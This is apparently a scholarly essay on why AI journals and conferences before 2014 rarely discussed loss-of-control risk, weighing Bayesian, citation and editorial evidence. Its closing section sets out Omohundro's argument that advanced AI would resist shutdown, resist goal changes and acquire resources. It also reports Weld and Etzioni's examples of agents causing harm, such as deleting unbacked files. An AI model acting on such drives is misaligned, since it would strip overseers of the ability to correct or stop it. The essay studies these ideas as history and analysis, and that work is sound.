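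One author publishes for ten years without mentioning loss of control. The probability of her silence is 0.90 if she rejects the concern, 0.99 if she is indifferent to it and 0.80 if she postpones it. Multiplying each by its prior of one third and dividing by the total gives new probabilities of 0.33 for rejection, 0.37 for indifference and 0.30 for postponement. These are all close to one third, so a historian learns almost nothing about her attitude from her silence.

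Now suppose twenty authors are silent, all share one attitude, and each decides independently what to write. Under rejection, the probability that all twenty stay silent is 0.90 to the twentieth power, or about 0.12. Under indifference it is 0.82, and under postponement 0.01. The new probabilities of rejection, indifference and postponement are 0.13, 0.86 and 0.01, which is a strong case for indifference.

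That case depends on the venue being willing to print a mention of the subject. If editors would have cut almost any mention, the chances of one being printed might be 0.002 under rejection, 0.001 under indifference and 0.002 under postponement. After the same twenty authors' silence, the three attitudes are then almost equally probable, at 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33.

The example also leaves out withheld concern. An author who hides her worry may be no more likely to mention control risk than one who has never thought about it. If each has a 0.01 chance of mentioning it, silence is equally probable under both attitudes, and a historian could not distinguish them by counting more silent authors. To favor indifference as the explanation, the historian would need some other reason to think that withheld concern was rare.

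### Why twenty authors may not count as twenty

The calculation treats the twenty authors' silences as independent evidence, but AI was a small field for much of the period. A handful of laboratories, including those at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, did much of the American research, largely with money from one defence agency. Students learned from their supervisors what belonged in a paper and later refereed other people's papers by the same standards. If five authors never mention the long-term future because the head of their laboratory never does, their five silences should count as one. If the twenty authors came from four such laboratories, the calculation should use four silences, which would lower the probability of indifference from 0.86 to 0.47.

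Authors who publish in the same venue also share its rules. Suppose a historian has not yet checked what the venue would print and thinks it equally likely to have been open or closed. With twenty silent authors, the probability of indifference is again only 0.47, and the probability that the venue was closed rises from 0.50 to 0.75, because people in a closed venue would have been silent whatever they thought. More silent authors do not strengthen the case for indifference. With a hundred, the probability of a closed venue rises to 0.87 and that of indifference falls slightly, to 0.44.

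Researchers in the field probably also differed in their attitudes. Moravec wrote openly about the danger, while some of Nilsson's colleagues avoided even the subject of human-level machines. If attitudes varied, the historian has to estimate what share of researchers held each one. Suppose she starts by treating every possible mix as equally likely and then finds twenty silent authors. She should now expect 30% of the field to have rejected control risk, 51% to have been indifferent and 19% to have been postponing the issue, which means about half the researchers would still have had some view on the matter.

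This table shows how much the answer for the same twenty authors changes with the assumptions. All twenty are assumed to share one attitude, except in the row on mixed attitudes.

| Assumptions about the twenty authors | Rejection | Indifference | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All silent and independent, open venue | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| All silent, but only four independent laboratories | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
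| All silent, even chance that the venue was closed | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| All silent, venue certainly closed | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| All silent, any mix of attitudes equally likely | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Nineteen silent, one mentions control risk, open venue | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The last row matters because the AI literature is almost, but not completely, silent. A single mention is enough to make rejection more probable than indifference. Archaeologists often disregard a lone find, such as a camel bone in a layer otherwise too early for camels, because objects move underground. But a paper that discusses control risk can't have entered the literature by a similar accident. At least one author had thought about the subject and got it past an editor, and the paper may also show what she thought of it.

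Anyone who dislikes these results can change the numbers, which is a weakness of the method. Wallach reports the philosopher Michael Strevens's objection that evidence is less objective the more its weight depends on background assumptions that scientists may assess differently. Duncan similarly says that an argument from silence depends heavily on the expert's judgment and on the audience's trust in that expert. Two historians who disagree about how freely AI researchers speculated in print could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same papers' silence.

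### Whether control risk was a sound idea

People often confuse what researchers believed with whether they were right. The reader who criticised Muehlhauser's timeline, for example, seems to have meant that if most qualified people didn't believe in an intelligence explosion, the idea probably had little merit.

The researchers' silence can be evidence that the danger was small only if they had thought about it. If they had considered control risk carefully and rejected it, their judgment would be some evidence, depending on how good their reasons were. If they had never heard of it, their silence is not evidence either way. Proof of widespread indifference would therefore remove one argument against control risk, but it would be no reason to think the danger was serious.

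Someone might also treat the lack of arguments in the journals as evidence against control risk itself, whatever the researchers believed. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) proves that, under certain conditions, failing to find a good argument for a claim lowers the probability that the claim is true. Suppose you don't know how many good arguments for the claim exist. The more there are, the more likely the claim is to be true, and the more likely you are to have found one. Finding none therefore suggests that few exist, which makes the claim less likely. By this reasoning, half a century of AI journals without an argument for control risk would be evidence against that risk.

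Eva and Hartmann themselves raise the most pressing objection, which is that a lack of arguments against the claim supports it in the same way, and a person who considers only one side is ignoring relevant evidence. They defend the one-sided version only for special cases. They take an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who thought that having no reason to believe in green goblins is what people normally mean by a proof that there are none.

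Control risk isn't like that, because a sceptic can offer independent arguments, such as that people could always unplug the machine, and nobody has yet found many arguments on either side in the main venues. The proof also assumes that the more arguments there were to find, the more likely someone was to find one, which is doubtful if nobody was looking. Anyone who looked outside the main venues could have read Wiener's and Good's arguments by 1965.

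### What each reading predicts

Even weak evidence from silence can help a historian decide where to look next. Brewer defends this use in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* with an example from geology. Some rocks, such as blueschist, seem to form only where one tectonic plate slides under another, and geologists find hardly any that are more than about a billion years old. Some take this as evidence that the plates were not yet moving as they do now. Those who disagree have to explain the missing rocks another way, perhaps by erosion or by a hotter Earth that recycled its crust faster, and geologists can then investigate those explanations.

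The five readings of the AI silence also differ in ways that historians can check. All five predict that the main venues would contain very little about control risk, but they make different predictions about whether researchers cited Wiener, Good and other early works on the subject, how they answered when asked (as in a 1972 poll), and what they wrote in private. These predictions are only tendencies, and they assume that a given reading fits most of the field. The claim that control risk was outside the remit concerns only the venues, so it makes no prediction about polls.

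| Reading | Print in the main venues | Citations | Anonymous polls | Private papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Very little, with an occasional rebuttal | A few, in passages that dispute the danger | Most answer that it is impossible or negligible | Dismissive remarks, sometimes with reasons |
| Indifference | Almost nothing | Very few, mostly for unrelated points | Many blanks and "don't knows"; answers that vary with the wording | Almost nothing |
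| Outside the remit | Almost nothing, though the same people may raise it in essays and popular books | Few in the main venues, more in essays | No prediction | Editors or referees who ask authors to cut such remarks |
| Postponement | An occasional remark about the distant future | A few, in closing sections on the long term | Most answer that it is possible, but give late dates | Discussion of how far off the problem is |
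| Withheld concern | Almost nothing, or reassurance | Very few, since a citation would draw attention | More worry than in signed work | Worry, along with reasons for keeping quiet |

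## What AI journals and conferences would print

The claim that control risk lay outside the remit of AI journals and conferences is easier to test than the other four readings, because historians can check what editors accepted. If it is right, the venues that didn't print papers on control risk shouldn't have printed papers on unemployment, war or other consequences of AI either. If they did, authors could probably have published on loss of control too, and we need another explanation for why so few did.

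### Why a paper might have had no room for it

Conference papers were short. The contents pages of IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Ninth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (II)* (1985) begin with five papers on logic programming that fill 19 pages in total, just under four pages each. An author had to state a problem, describe a method, report a result and cite earlier work in that space. Reviewers could judge whether the method was sound, but they had no way to check a paragraph on whether some future machine might escape human control, and an author lost nothing by cutting it to make room for another example. A whole paper on the subject would have been even harder to place, because it would have had no program, theorem or experiment to report.

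Many scientists also thought that such matters didn't belong in a scientific paper. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who traces this ideal of value-free science to the 1960s. Scientists who hold it try to keep social, ethical and political values out of their scientific reasoning. Nearly all of the pre-2014 AI literature dates from the 1960s or later.

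Calls for papers are of limited help in establishing what these venues would print. Bundy (1982), in *Call for Papers for IJCAI-83*, gave the conference's goal as "to promote scientific interchange, within and between all subfields of Artificial Intelligence". Control risk was not a subfield in 1982, so a programme committee would have struggled to find a specialist to review a paper on it, but nothing in Bundy's wording rules the subject out. To find out whether organisers ever invited papers on AI's consequences, a historian would have to collect the calls for IJCAI, AAAI and NIPS year by year, along with the scope statements of *Artificial Intelligence*, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and *AI Magazine*. Even a complete set would show only what organisers thought to ask for, and reviewers may have accepted papers on other subjects.

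### The social topics that did appear

*AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes for its members, printed articles on social questions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this enthusiastically, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He gave an economic and a psychological reason why they feared it anyway, and ended with the difficulties of moving to an economy that needs much less human labor. In a reply in the Winter 1985 issue, he was accused of overlooking the pollution and mineral depletion that higher production would bring.

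So the editors of *AI Magazine* were willing to print speculation about the future of society, and an objection to it. The magazine's remit can't explain why a researcher with similar thoughts about control risk would have kept them out of its pages. But Nilsson had recently been president of AAAI, and a less prominent author might have had more trouble getting published.

Nilsson's article is much weaker evidence of what the main venues would print, because it appeared in a members' magazine rather than a research journal. Nilsson himself seems to have kept the two kinds of publication separate. He had already written about jobs and income for a meeting on the impacts of AI, whose papers Trappl and Vasko collected in 1983 for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a policy research centre in Austria. Other contributors wrote about education and what people learn about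 themselves from AI. Nilsson, who also wrote a technical textbook, published his considered view of AI's social consequences in a policy collection and a magazine. A historian who read only his technical work could easily conclude that he had never thought about those consequences.

The main conferences sometimes printed papers on such subjects too. In 1973, IJCAI printed Firschein and colleagues' poll of AI researchers. Its 1985 proceedings include Yorick Wilks's *Responsible Computers?*, a paper by Marshall Willick on whether the law might recognise computers as persons, and one by Henry Thompson on giving power to automatic decision-making systems. Thompson's subject is fairly close to control risk. Weld and Etzioni's paper on preventing harm by software agents appeared at AAAI in 1994. These are a handful of papers among thousands, but they refute the strict version of the remit reading,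 which holds that the main conferences would print nothing about AI's effects on people.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. The first volume of the 1985 proceedings, as indexed in dblp's *9th IJCAI 1985*, opens with a group of papers headed "AI and Education". They cover topics such as a program that teaches geometry and another that teaches the programming language LISP, but none of the titles suggests a discussion of what computers might do to schools. Education got into the main track as a technical problem. Weld and Etzioni likewise treated harm as a technical problem, proposing ways to build agents that avoid it. Nobody in 1985 had a method for controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers, so an author who wanted to raise the problem would have had little technical work to report.

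Military use is harder to compare, because a paper on recognising tanks is an ordinary technical paper whatever anyone thinks of military AI. The relevant comparison is the argument over whether to build such systems, and some of that took place outside AI journals and conferences. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman criticised the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme, a large plan to develop AI for the armed forces. They were plainly worried about one danger from AI, and they published their criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons. If researchers who worried about loss of control did the same, their concern would be missing from the AI journals too.

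These examples can't show whether reviewers treated control risk worse than other social topics. Prates and colleagues searched paper titles from the four big conferences between 1981 and 2013 and found only 57 ethics words. If a tenth of those had concerned control risk, there would have been about six papers in 33 years, and if a fiftieth had, there would have been one. So the conferences could have treated control risk just as they treated unemployment or privacy and still printed almost nothing about it.

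Outlets made for such questions are a better place to look. AAAI's workshops concentrated on narrow technical topics in the mid-1980s, so they were not an obvious choice. But from 1987 the journal *AI & Society* invited work on the social consequences of AI, so its remit would not explain an absence of papers on control risk. If its first twenty volumes hardly mention the subject, that would be good evidence that people who wrote about AI and society weren't thinking about it. It would be weaker evidence about technical researchers, many of whom never wrote for the journal.

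The conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, began in 2008. The first proceedings included Omohundro's paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to have, which Russell and Norvig cited in their textbook. These conferences therefore published work on control risk from the start. But the organisers probably attracted people who were already interested in the subject, so its early appearance doesn't show that other AI researchers had been waiting for a chance to publish on it.

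### What authors wrote when NeurIPS asked

In 2020 NeurIPS gave every author an opportunity to discuss risks by requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, so authors no longer had to cut technical material to make room for it. Those who thought the question didn't apply to their work could say so.

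Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They judged that 185 authors or teams, about 10%, had opted out. The rate was 25% for papers on theory and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The statements averaged 169 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

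Ashurst and colleagues searched the statements for synonyms of "negative" to see how many authors raised harms. They found at least one in 80% of the statements, and synonyms of "positive" in 90%. They call these counts a crude proxy. A search for synonyms would miss an author who wrote only that her program might put people out of work.

Even so, ordinary papers mentioned harms far less often. Of the 53 influential papers from 2018–19 that Birhane and colleagues read, only two, or about 4%, mentioned any harm. Differences in the samples and measures are unlikely to explain the gap between 4% and roughly 80%. Machine-learning researchers had evidently been leaving out harms that they could name when asked.

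But they may not have been worrying about harm before they were asked to write about it. In a small survey of researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, the majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and many called it a burden. Some may have formed their opinions while writing it, so an author whose statement mentions a harm could have been indifferent before the request.

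Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements, chosen at random, and sorted the consequences into themes:

| Theme | Share of statements | Examples of what authors wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Savings in time, money or computing |
| Bias | 24% | Discriminatory decisions; bias in the statistical sense |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Errors, and attacks on a system |
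| Privacy | 19% | Surveillance and the protection of personal data |
| Generalisability | 15% | Use of a method on new problems or at larger scale |
| Accuracy | 13% | Better predictions |
| Interpretability | 10% | Whether people can understand a model |
| Environment | 10% | Energy use and climate models |
| Labour | 6% | Lost jobs and higher productivity |
| Media | 6% | Fake news and doctored images |
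| Democratisation | 6% | Wider access to the technology |

Six years after *Superintelligence*, authors had space to discuss loss of control and were asked an open question about the future, but they wrote about bias, privacy, energy and jobs. The request seems to have prompted them to discuss harms in general, but control risk did not emerge as a recurring concern. This is evidence against lack of room being the whole explanation for the earlier silence.

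This evidence is not conclusive, because the organisers asked authors about the impact of their own work. A researcher who has found a faster way to remove noise from photographs may be alarmed about superintelligence without thinking that her method brings it closer. Some authors considered only immediate effects, which one of them took to mean the next six months. Only about 10% of the 300 statements mentioned when the consequences might arrive, usually by separating immediate effects from later ones.

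A few authors could also have mentioned loss of control without it becoming a theme. The word "safety" occurs 202 times in the full collection, but it may sometimes refer to self-driving cars. Ashurst and colleagues published the statements as a dataset, so anyone could search all 1,898 for loss of control and read the results.

The statements were also not necessarily candid. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers had an incentive to choose minor risks, or risks that didn't threaten their own interests or their employers'; about 13% of the papers had an author from Google. Other authors copied the sentence that the organisers had offered to anyone who foresaw no consequences. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which included a question on whether authors had discussed possible negative impacts. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit,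 which NeurIPS raised by one page.

The 2020 statements probably discuss harms in general more than statements written in 1980 would have, but they could discuss control risk either more or less. By 2020 researchers had heard years of public argument about biased and intrusive software, and they could consult unofficial guides with sample statements. An author in 1980 had no such help and might have left the section blank. But her field was small and its founders openly hoped to build machines as intelligent as people, so a question about the future might have made her think of those machines. Many of the 2020 authors worked on optimisation or statistics and would never have claimed to be building a mind.

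### A study design from computer security

Computer security researchers have studied a similar silence in their own field. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examines how the four leading security conferences came to deal with research ethics. It combines a keyword count of papers from 2000 to 2024 with 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and interviews with 20 researchers, half senior and half junior.

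For the count, they searched full texts rather than titles. They built their list of terms by picking out words characteristic of paper sections with some form of "ethics" in the heading, then pruned the list by hand. Ethics terms were largely absent well into the late 2000s, but 22.3% of the papers from 2024 contained at least one. They stopped at 2024 because one of the conferences, USENIX Security, made an ethics section compulsory the following year, so a mention of ethics no longer showed that the author had chosen to bring it up.

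The calls for papers changed in a similar way. USENIX Security included a single sentence on ethics in 2013, and the other three conferences followed between 2015 and 2017. Someone who read only the calls and the papers might conclude that security researchers didn't think about ethics before about 2010.

The interviews show that this would be wrong. In the 2000s, programme committees were small enough to meet in one room and discuss every submission. Senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that, before deciding what to accept, committees raised ethical concerns at those meetings about, for example, studies of leaked personal data or botnets (networks of hijacked computers). One described ethics as "an implicit question for the reviewers". None of these concerns appeared in the calls. The calls did not mention even the *Menlo Report* of 2012, a framework for ethical research on information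 technology, until 2022.

Historians of AI could copy the design. Besides doing a full-text count, they would code calls for papers and review forms for mentions of control risk, and ask former programme chairs what their committees had discussed. One person's memory of an argument over a paper on machine takeover would be better evidence than any number of calls that don't mention the subject.

Some of this would be harder for AI. Hantke and colleagues could learn the vocabulary of ethics from sections with that word in the heading, but hardly any older AI paper has a section on losing control. They obtained review forms going back only to 2019, mostly through an electronic submission system, and the paper forms of the 1970s may be gone. Many people who ran the early AI conferences have died, and the public argument that began in 2014 may have influenced the survivors' memories. The programme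 chairs of the 1990s and 2000s would be a sensible place to start.

The comparison is also limited because ethics in the security study mostly concerns harm that a particular piece of research might do, such as exposing the people whose data it uses. Reviewers have to consider such harm before accepting a paper, but they can accept a paper on planning without asking where AI as a whole is heading. Members of AI committees may therefore have had no discussions of that question to remember.

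### Who drew the boundary

Researchers had to work within the remit of journals and conferences, but they also helped set it, because the editors and reviewers who decided what counted as a proper subject were researchers themselves. The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this kind of activity boundary-work, in which scientists pick out certain features of science and use them to class other intellectual activities as non-science.

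One of his examples is the dispute in early 19th-century Edinburgh over phrenology, the attempt to read character from the shape of the skull. Phrenologists wanted recognition as scientists, and the city's anatomists opposed them. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely admitted phrenological questions to its debates, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let George Combe, the phrenologists' leader, form a section. Phrenology was in a sense outside the Royal Society's remit, but this was because anatomists had considered it and rejected it, partly on intellectual grounds and partly because it threatened their authority. A historian who found little phrenology in the Society's records could conclude that it was outside the remit and miss the reason. The anatomists still took some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology, without admitting Combe to the scientific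 community.

If AI researchers kept control risk out in the same way, a journal's remit would itself be a way of rejecting the topic. An editor who thought machine takeover was science fiction could have turned away papers about it as "not technical", and the journal would then have appeared just to cover other subjects.

Researchers can also draw a boundary to protect themselves. Gieryn describes a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, written when officials wanted to restrict scientific communication because they feared it was helping the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university research from its technological uses and argued that the leaks came from the technology. When the same panel wanted better funding, it stressed how much technology depended on basic science. Gieryn doesn't accuse the panel of bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied.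 AI researchers had a similar reason to promise sponsors useful machines while treating the dangers as somebody else's subject. They could do this kind of boundary-work whether they rejected concerns about those dangers or privately held them.

Boundary-work is a weak explanation on its own because it can fit almost any absence. The Edinburgh case is convincing because phrenologists asked for admission and scientific bodies refused them. For control risk, a historian would need to find someone who tried to publish on it and see what happened.

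Rejected manuscripts and their referees' reports would be the most useful records. They could show whether a referee dismissed the idea of losing control, for example by writing that a machine can do only what its programmer tells it, or found the paper interesting but thought it belonged in a philosophy journal. But editors are often polite, and may write "outside our scope" to an author whose idea they think is silly. The historian should check how the same editor treated equally speculative papers on other subjects. An editor who accepted an essay on mass unemployment but refused one on control risk as too speculative probably objected to the idea.

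Drafts would show whether editors asked authors to cut remarks about the future from otherwise ordinary papers. Submission lists would show whether journals received any papers on control risk. If a journal received none in twenty years, its editors never had to decide whether to print one. Authors may have expected rejection, or may never have thought of submitting one.

A historian who wants to know why a particular paper never appeared is more likely to find out from the editors' letters than from official minutes. For example, the minutes that AAAI printed in its magazine before IJCAI-85 include a Publications Committee report recommending that the association obtain the copyright to magazine articles and conference papers. The members also voted to put the abstracts of conference papers in the public domain.

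## What citation counts can show

Citations of published work on control risk are evidence of who knew about it, because an author who cites a work has at least come across it or someone else's reference to it. Editors' letters might explain why other papers on the subject were never published.

A citation count is the number of later works that list a given work among their references. It doesn't record why they cited it or what their authors thought of it. Suppose that by 1990 only five AI papers had cited Good's article on the ultraintelligent machine (the figure is invented). That count would be unsurprising if most researchers had read the article and thought it absurd, read it and not cared, or never opened the volume it appeared in. It would also be unsurprising if they had agreed with every word, since they would have had no reason to cite it in a paper on parsing English sentences.

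A high citation count would show that the article was widely known, but not that the citing authors cared about its warning, since they might have cited it for something else.

### How often scientists cite a work to disagree with it

Scientists seldom cite work to say that it is wrong, so a historian who suspects that AI researchers rejected Good's or Wiener's views may find few papers that cite them to say so.

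Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, studied 15,731 articles published in the *Journal of Immunology* between 1998 and 2007. Immunologists sorted 15,000 citations by hand, marking one as negative if the author reported a failed replication, a disagreement or an inconsistency with earlier work. A program trained on these examples then classified all 762,355 citations in the articles and marked 18,304 (2.4%) as negative. The team also checked 2,860 citations by hand in the mathematics section of *PLOS ONE*, and 1.7% were negative.

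Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched the citing sentences in nearly four million articles from 2000 to 2015 for signs of disagreement. They ran 65 searches for words such as "contradict", "controversy" and "no consensus", either alone or close to a word like "studies" or "results". Two people checked about 50 sentences from each search, and the team kept only the 23 searches in which both accepted at least 80% of the sentences as real disagreement. These searches found disagreement in 0.31% of all citing sentences. The rate was highest in the social sciences and humanities, at 0.61%, and lowest in mathematics and computer science, at 0.06%.

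The two figures for mathematical subjects differ by a factor of nearly 30, probably in part because Lamers and colleagues discarded any search that produced many false hits and so missed authors who disagreed in less obvious words. Neither figure comes from the literature in question. Lamers and colleagues used Elsevier's journals, and Elsevier publishes *Artificial Intelligence* but not the proceedings of AAAI, IJCAI or NIPS.

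For each of these rates, the table gives the chance that a work would receive no critical citations if the citing authors decided independently.

| Citations received | At 0.06% | At 1.7% | At 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 71% | 62% |
| 50 | 97% | 42% | 30% |
| 200 | 89% | 3% | 1% |

If a historian found fifty citations of Good and no rebuttals, this would be weak evidence against rejection of the idea. If she started from even odds and assumed that only people who rejected the idea would write a rebuttal, she would lower her probability of rejection to 0.30 using the rate from *PLOS ONE*, and to 0.49 using the rate for computer science.

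A paper making a claim that most of its field thought false might attract more criticism than the average paper. If one citation in ten were critical, fifty citations with no critical ones among them would be very unlikely. But researchers who thought the claim silly would probably not have cited the paper fifty times, and with only five citations there would be a 59% chance that none were critical.

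Catalini and colleagues also found that critics concentrate on papers already getting attention. Papers with negative citations had more citations overall, and the criticism tended to come in the first few years after publication, from people in the same discipline who were socially close to the authors. The criticism was mostly about findings, and 84% of the negative citations appeared in results and discussion sections. Good's warning contained no experimental findings to contradict.

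This gives some support to the reader who told Muehlhauser that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. He was probably right that a lack of printed criticism means little. He also claimed that researchers had privately rejected the idea, but the lack of criticism isn't evidence of that.

### Reading the citations instead of counting them

A historian can learn more from the citation context, the sentence or passage in which an author cites a work. The procedure would have four steps:

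1. Choose the early works on control risk before looking up who cited them.
2. Collect the citations of each work by year, keeping those from before 2014 separate.
3. Sort the citing works into the main venues of AI and everything else.
4. Code each citation context as use, endorsement, dismissal or passing mention.

Working from a fixed list prevents the historian from picking works whose citations suit her theory. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, can serve as the list, since he compiled it in 2012 for another purpose and ended it at 1993. Wiener's 1960 article should be added, and the plays and novels removed, since a technical paper had little reason to cite them. The complaint that Muehlhauser cherry-picked his sources matters less here than it did for his history, because the list determines only where to look, not what the citing authors wrote. But a list without sceptics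 could miss a researcher who rejected control risk and cited a fellow sceptic without mentioning Good.

In the fourth step, a citation counts as "use" if the author builds on a method or result, "endorsement" if she agrees with a claim, and "dismissal" if she calls the claim false or not worth worrying about. A passing mention expresses no view. The coder should also record which part of the cited work the author had in mind, because someone can endorse Good's views on memory without having any opinion on his warning. As in the full-text count, two people should code the citations separately, without knowing which reading the historian favours.

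A historian could use these codes to test most of the predictions about citations in the earlier table. The exception is withheld concern, which the historian couldn't tell from indifference by looking at citations.

### Good's 1965 article

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is a difficult case because the warning takes up so little of it. Only four of the roughly 50 pages of main text are about ultraintelligent machines and their value, and the condition that the machine must tell us how to keep it under control is a single clause.

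About 20 pages of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* cover cell assemblies, groups of neurons that the psychologist Donald Hebb had used to explain thought. Good added smaller units, which he called subassemblies, to Hebb's theory and tried to explain how a brain or machine might physically store meanings. Another 11 pages cover recall, including the problem of estimating the probability of events that have never happened. A neuroscientist or a statistician could cite any of this without being interested in control. An online abstract of the paper moves from machines that design better machines to the subassembly theory without mentioning control in between.

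Even a citation of the four relevant pages might not be about the danger. Good opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, though he admitted that the value might be negative. An author who cited him approvingly could have been agreeing that we need the machine soon.

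Good also described an objection that a citation search would probably miss. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. A speaker at an engineering meeting made a similar point, but Good did not know whether the published report included it. He took these remarks as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion, so in his view some sceptics hadn't thought of the argument, rather than having considered and rejected it.

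In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 chapter, Good recalled that around the time of Turing's 1950 article most scientists denied that intelligent machines were feasible. At meetings on computing, he wrote, people often repeated the cliché that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. They doubted that machines could think, which is not quite the same as considering the risk of losing control of them and dismissing it. But a scientist who was sure that machines would never think had no reason to consider that risk.

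Good published the idea several times, which also complicates the count. In the 1962 chapter, he predicted that machines would cause an "explosive" development in science, guessed that it would happen in 1978, and wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. In a 1959 IBM research report, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he warned more bluntly that the outcome might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". A researcher impressed by Good's warning could have cited any of these, so a historian who counts citations only to the 1965 article will underestimate his influence.

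In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz closely echoed the opening line of Good's article, but wrote only that survival "may" depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. He had evidently noticed the danger, though he thought that merely intelligent people were unlikely to predict what such a machine would do. The AI researcher Donald Michie had also used Good's article, in 1972.

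The next citations that are easy to find are much later. Russell and Norvig's 2009 quotation, as MIRI reproduces it, includes the clause about control. It is a sympathetic citation in a main venue, but it came 44 years after the article. In *The Singularity*, published in a philosophy journal, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) credits Good with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion and analyses it rather than mentioning it in passing. Neither citation helps much in working out what AI researchers thought in 1970 or 1985. For that, someone would need to trace the less famous citations in between, including those of the subassembly theory.

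### Weld and Etzioni's call to arms

Good's article appeared outside the main venues, so researchers could easily have missed it. Weld and Etzioni published *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) at AAAI, where their colleagues would have seen it. They subtitled it "a call to arms" and argued that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe.

"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives modest examples of harm. A software agent told to free some disk space deletes files that nobody has backed up. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. In both cases the machine obeys its order and causes harm because nobody told it what else mattered.

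Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint on the agent's plans. In the definitions, C is a condition such as "this file exists or has a copy on tape", W₀ is the state of the world at the start, and Wₙ is the state after the last of n actions:

- *dont-disturb*(C): if C is true in W₀, it must still be true after every action.
- *restore*(C): if C is true in W₀, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

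The first kind takes priority over the user's orders, which take priority over the second kind. The agent has to refuse to delete the only copy of a file. If its orders allow, it also has to close any drawers it has opened. It isn't responsible for problems that were there when it started.

Before the planning program adds an action, it checks whether any effect of the action would break a *dont-disturb* constraint. If so, it can try to avoid the problem, for example by copying the file to tape, or it can try another action. The check is fast, but the method assumes that the agent has all the relevant information about the world, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable results. Weld and Etzioni listed these assumptions among the problems still to solve.

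Weld and Etzioni's paper isn't quite about control risk as defined here, since an agent that tidies a disk is nowhere near as intelligent as a person. They said that the "positronic brain" of Isaac Asimov's stories was not yet within reach, so they worked with the planning programs of their day. They postponed the harder problem in that limited sense, but they didn't say how likely or how distant they thought it was.

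Weld and Etzioni cite Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround* and Nancy Leveson's 1986 survey of software safety, but not Turing, Wiener or Good. Most AI papers had no reason to cite those three, so we usually can't infer anything from their absence. But this paper was about how to stop machines from harming people while obeying orders, and citing Wiener would have been natural because he had warned about that danger. Weld and Etzioni most likely didn't know his article or didn't think of it, although conference papers were short and they may have preferred to use their references for work on planning. They certainly cared about preventing harm, and if they took their inspiration from science fiction, others in the field may also have known the danger mainly as fiction.

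At least one paper responded to *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) before 2014. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on intelligent agents. A search limited to the main conferences would not find it, and anyone coding the literature would have to read it to see how far Pynadath and Tambe agreed with the call.

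Citations from after 2014 need to be counted separately, because a high total today could come from later interest. Since about 2016, researchers have worked on much the same problem under the name "side effects", and some have good reason to cite a 1994 paper that anticipated it.

### Omohundro's basic drives

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) addressed control risk much more directly. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

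The argument starts from a system that pursues a goal and can predict the effects of its actions. The system is less likely to reach its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. It can usually achieve more with more computing power, money or materials, so it has a reason to acquire them, whatever the goal is. The argument does not require the system to dislike people.

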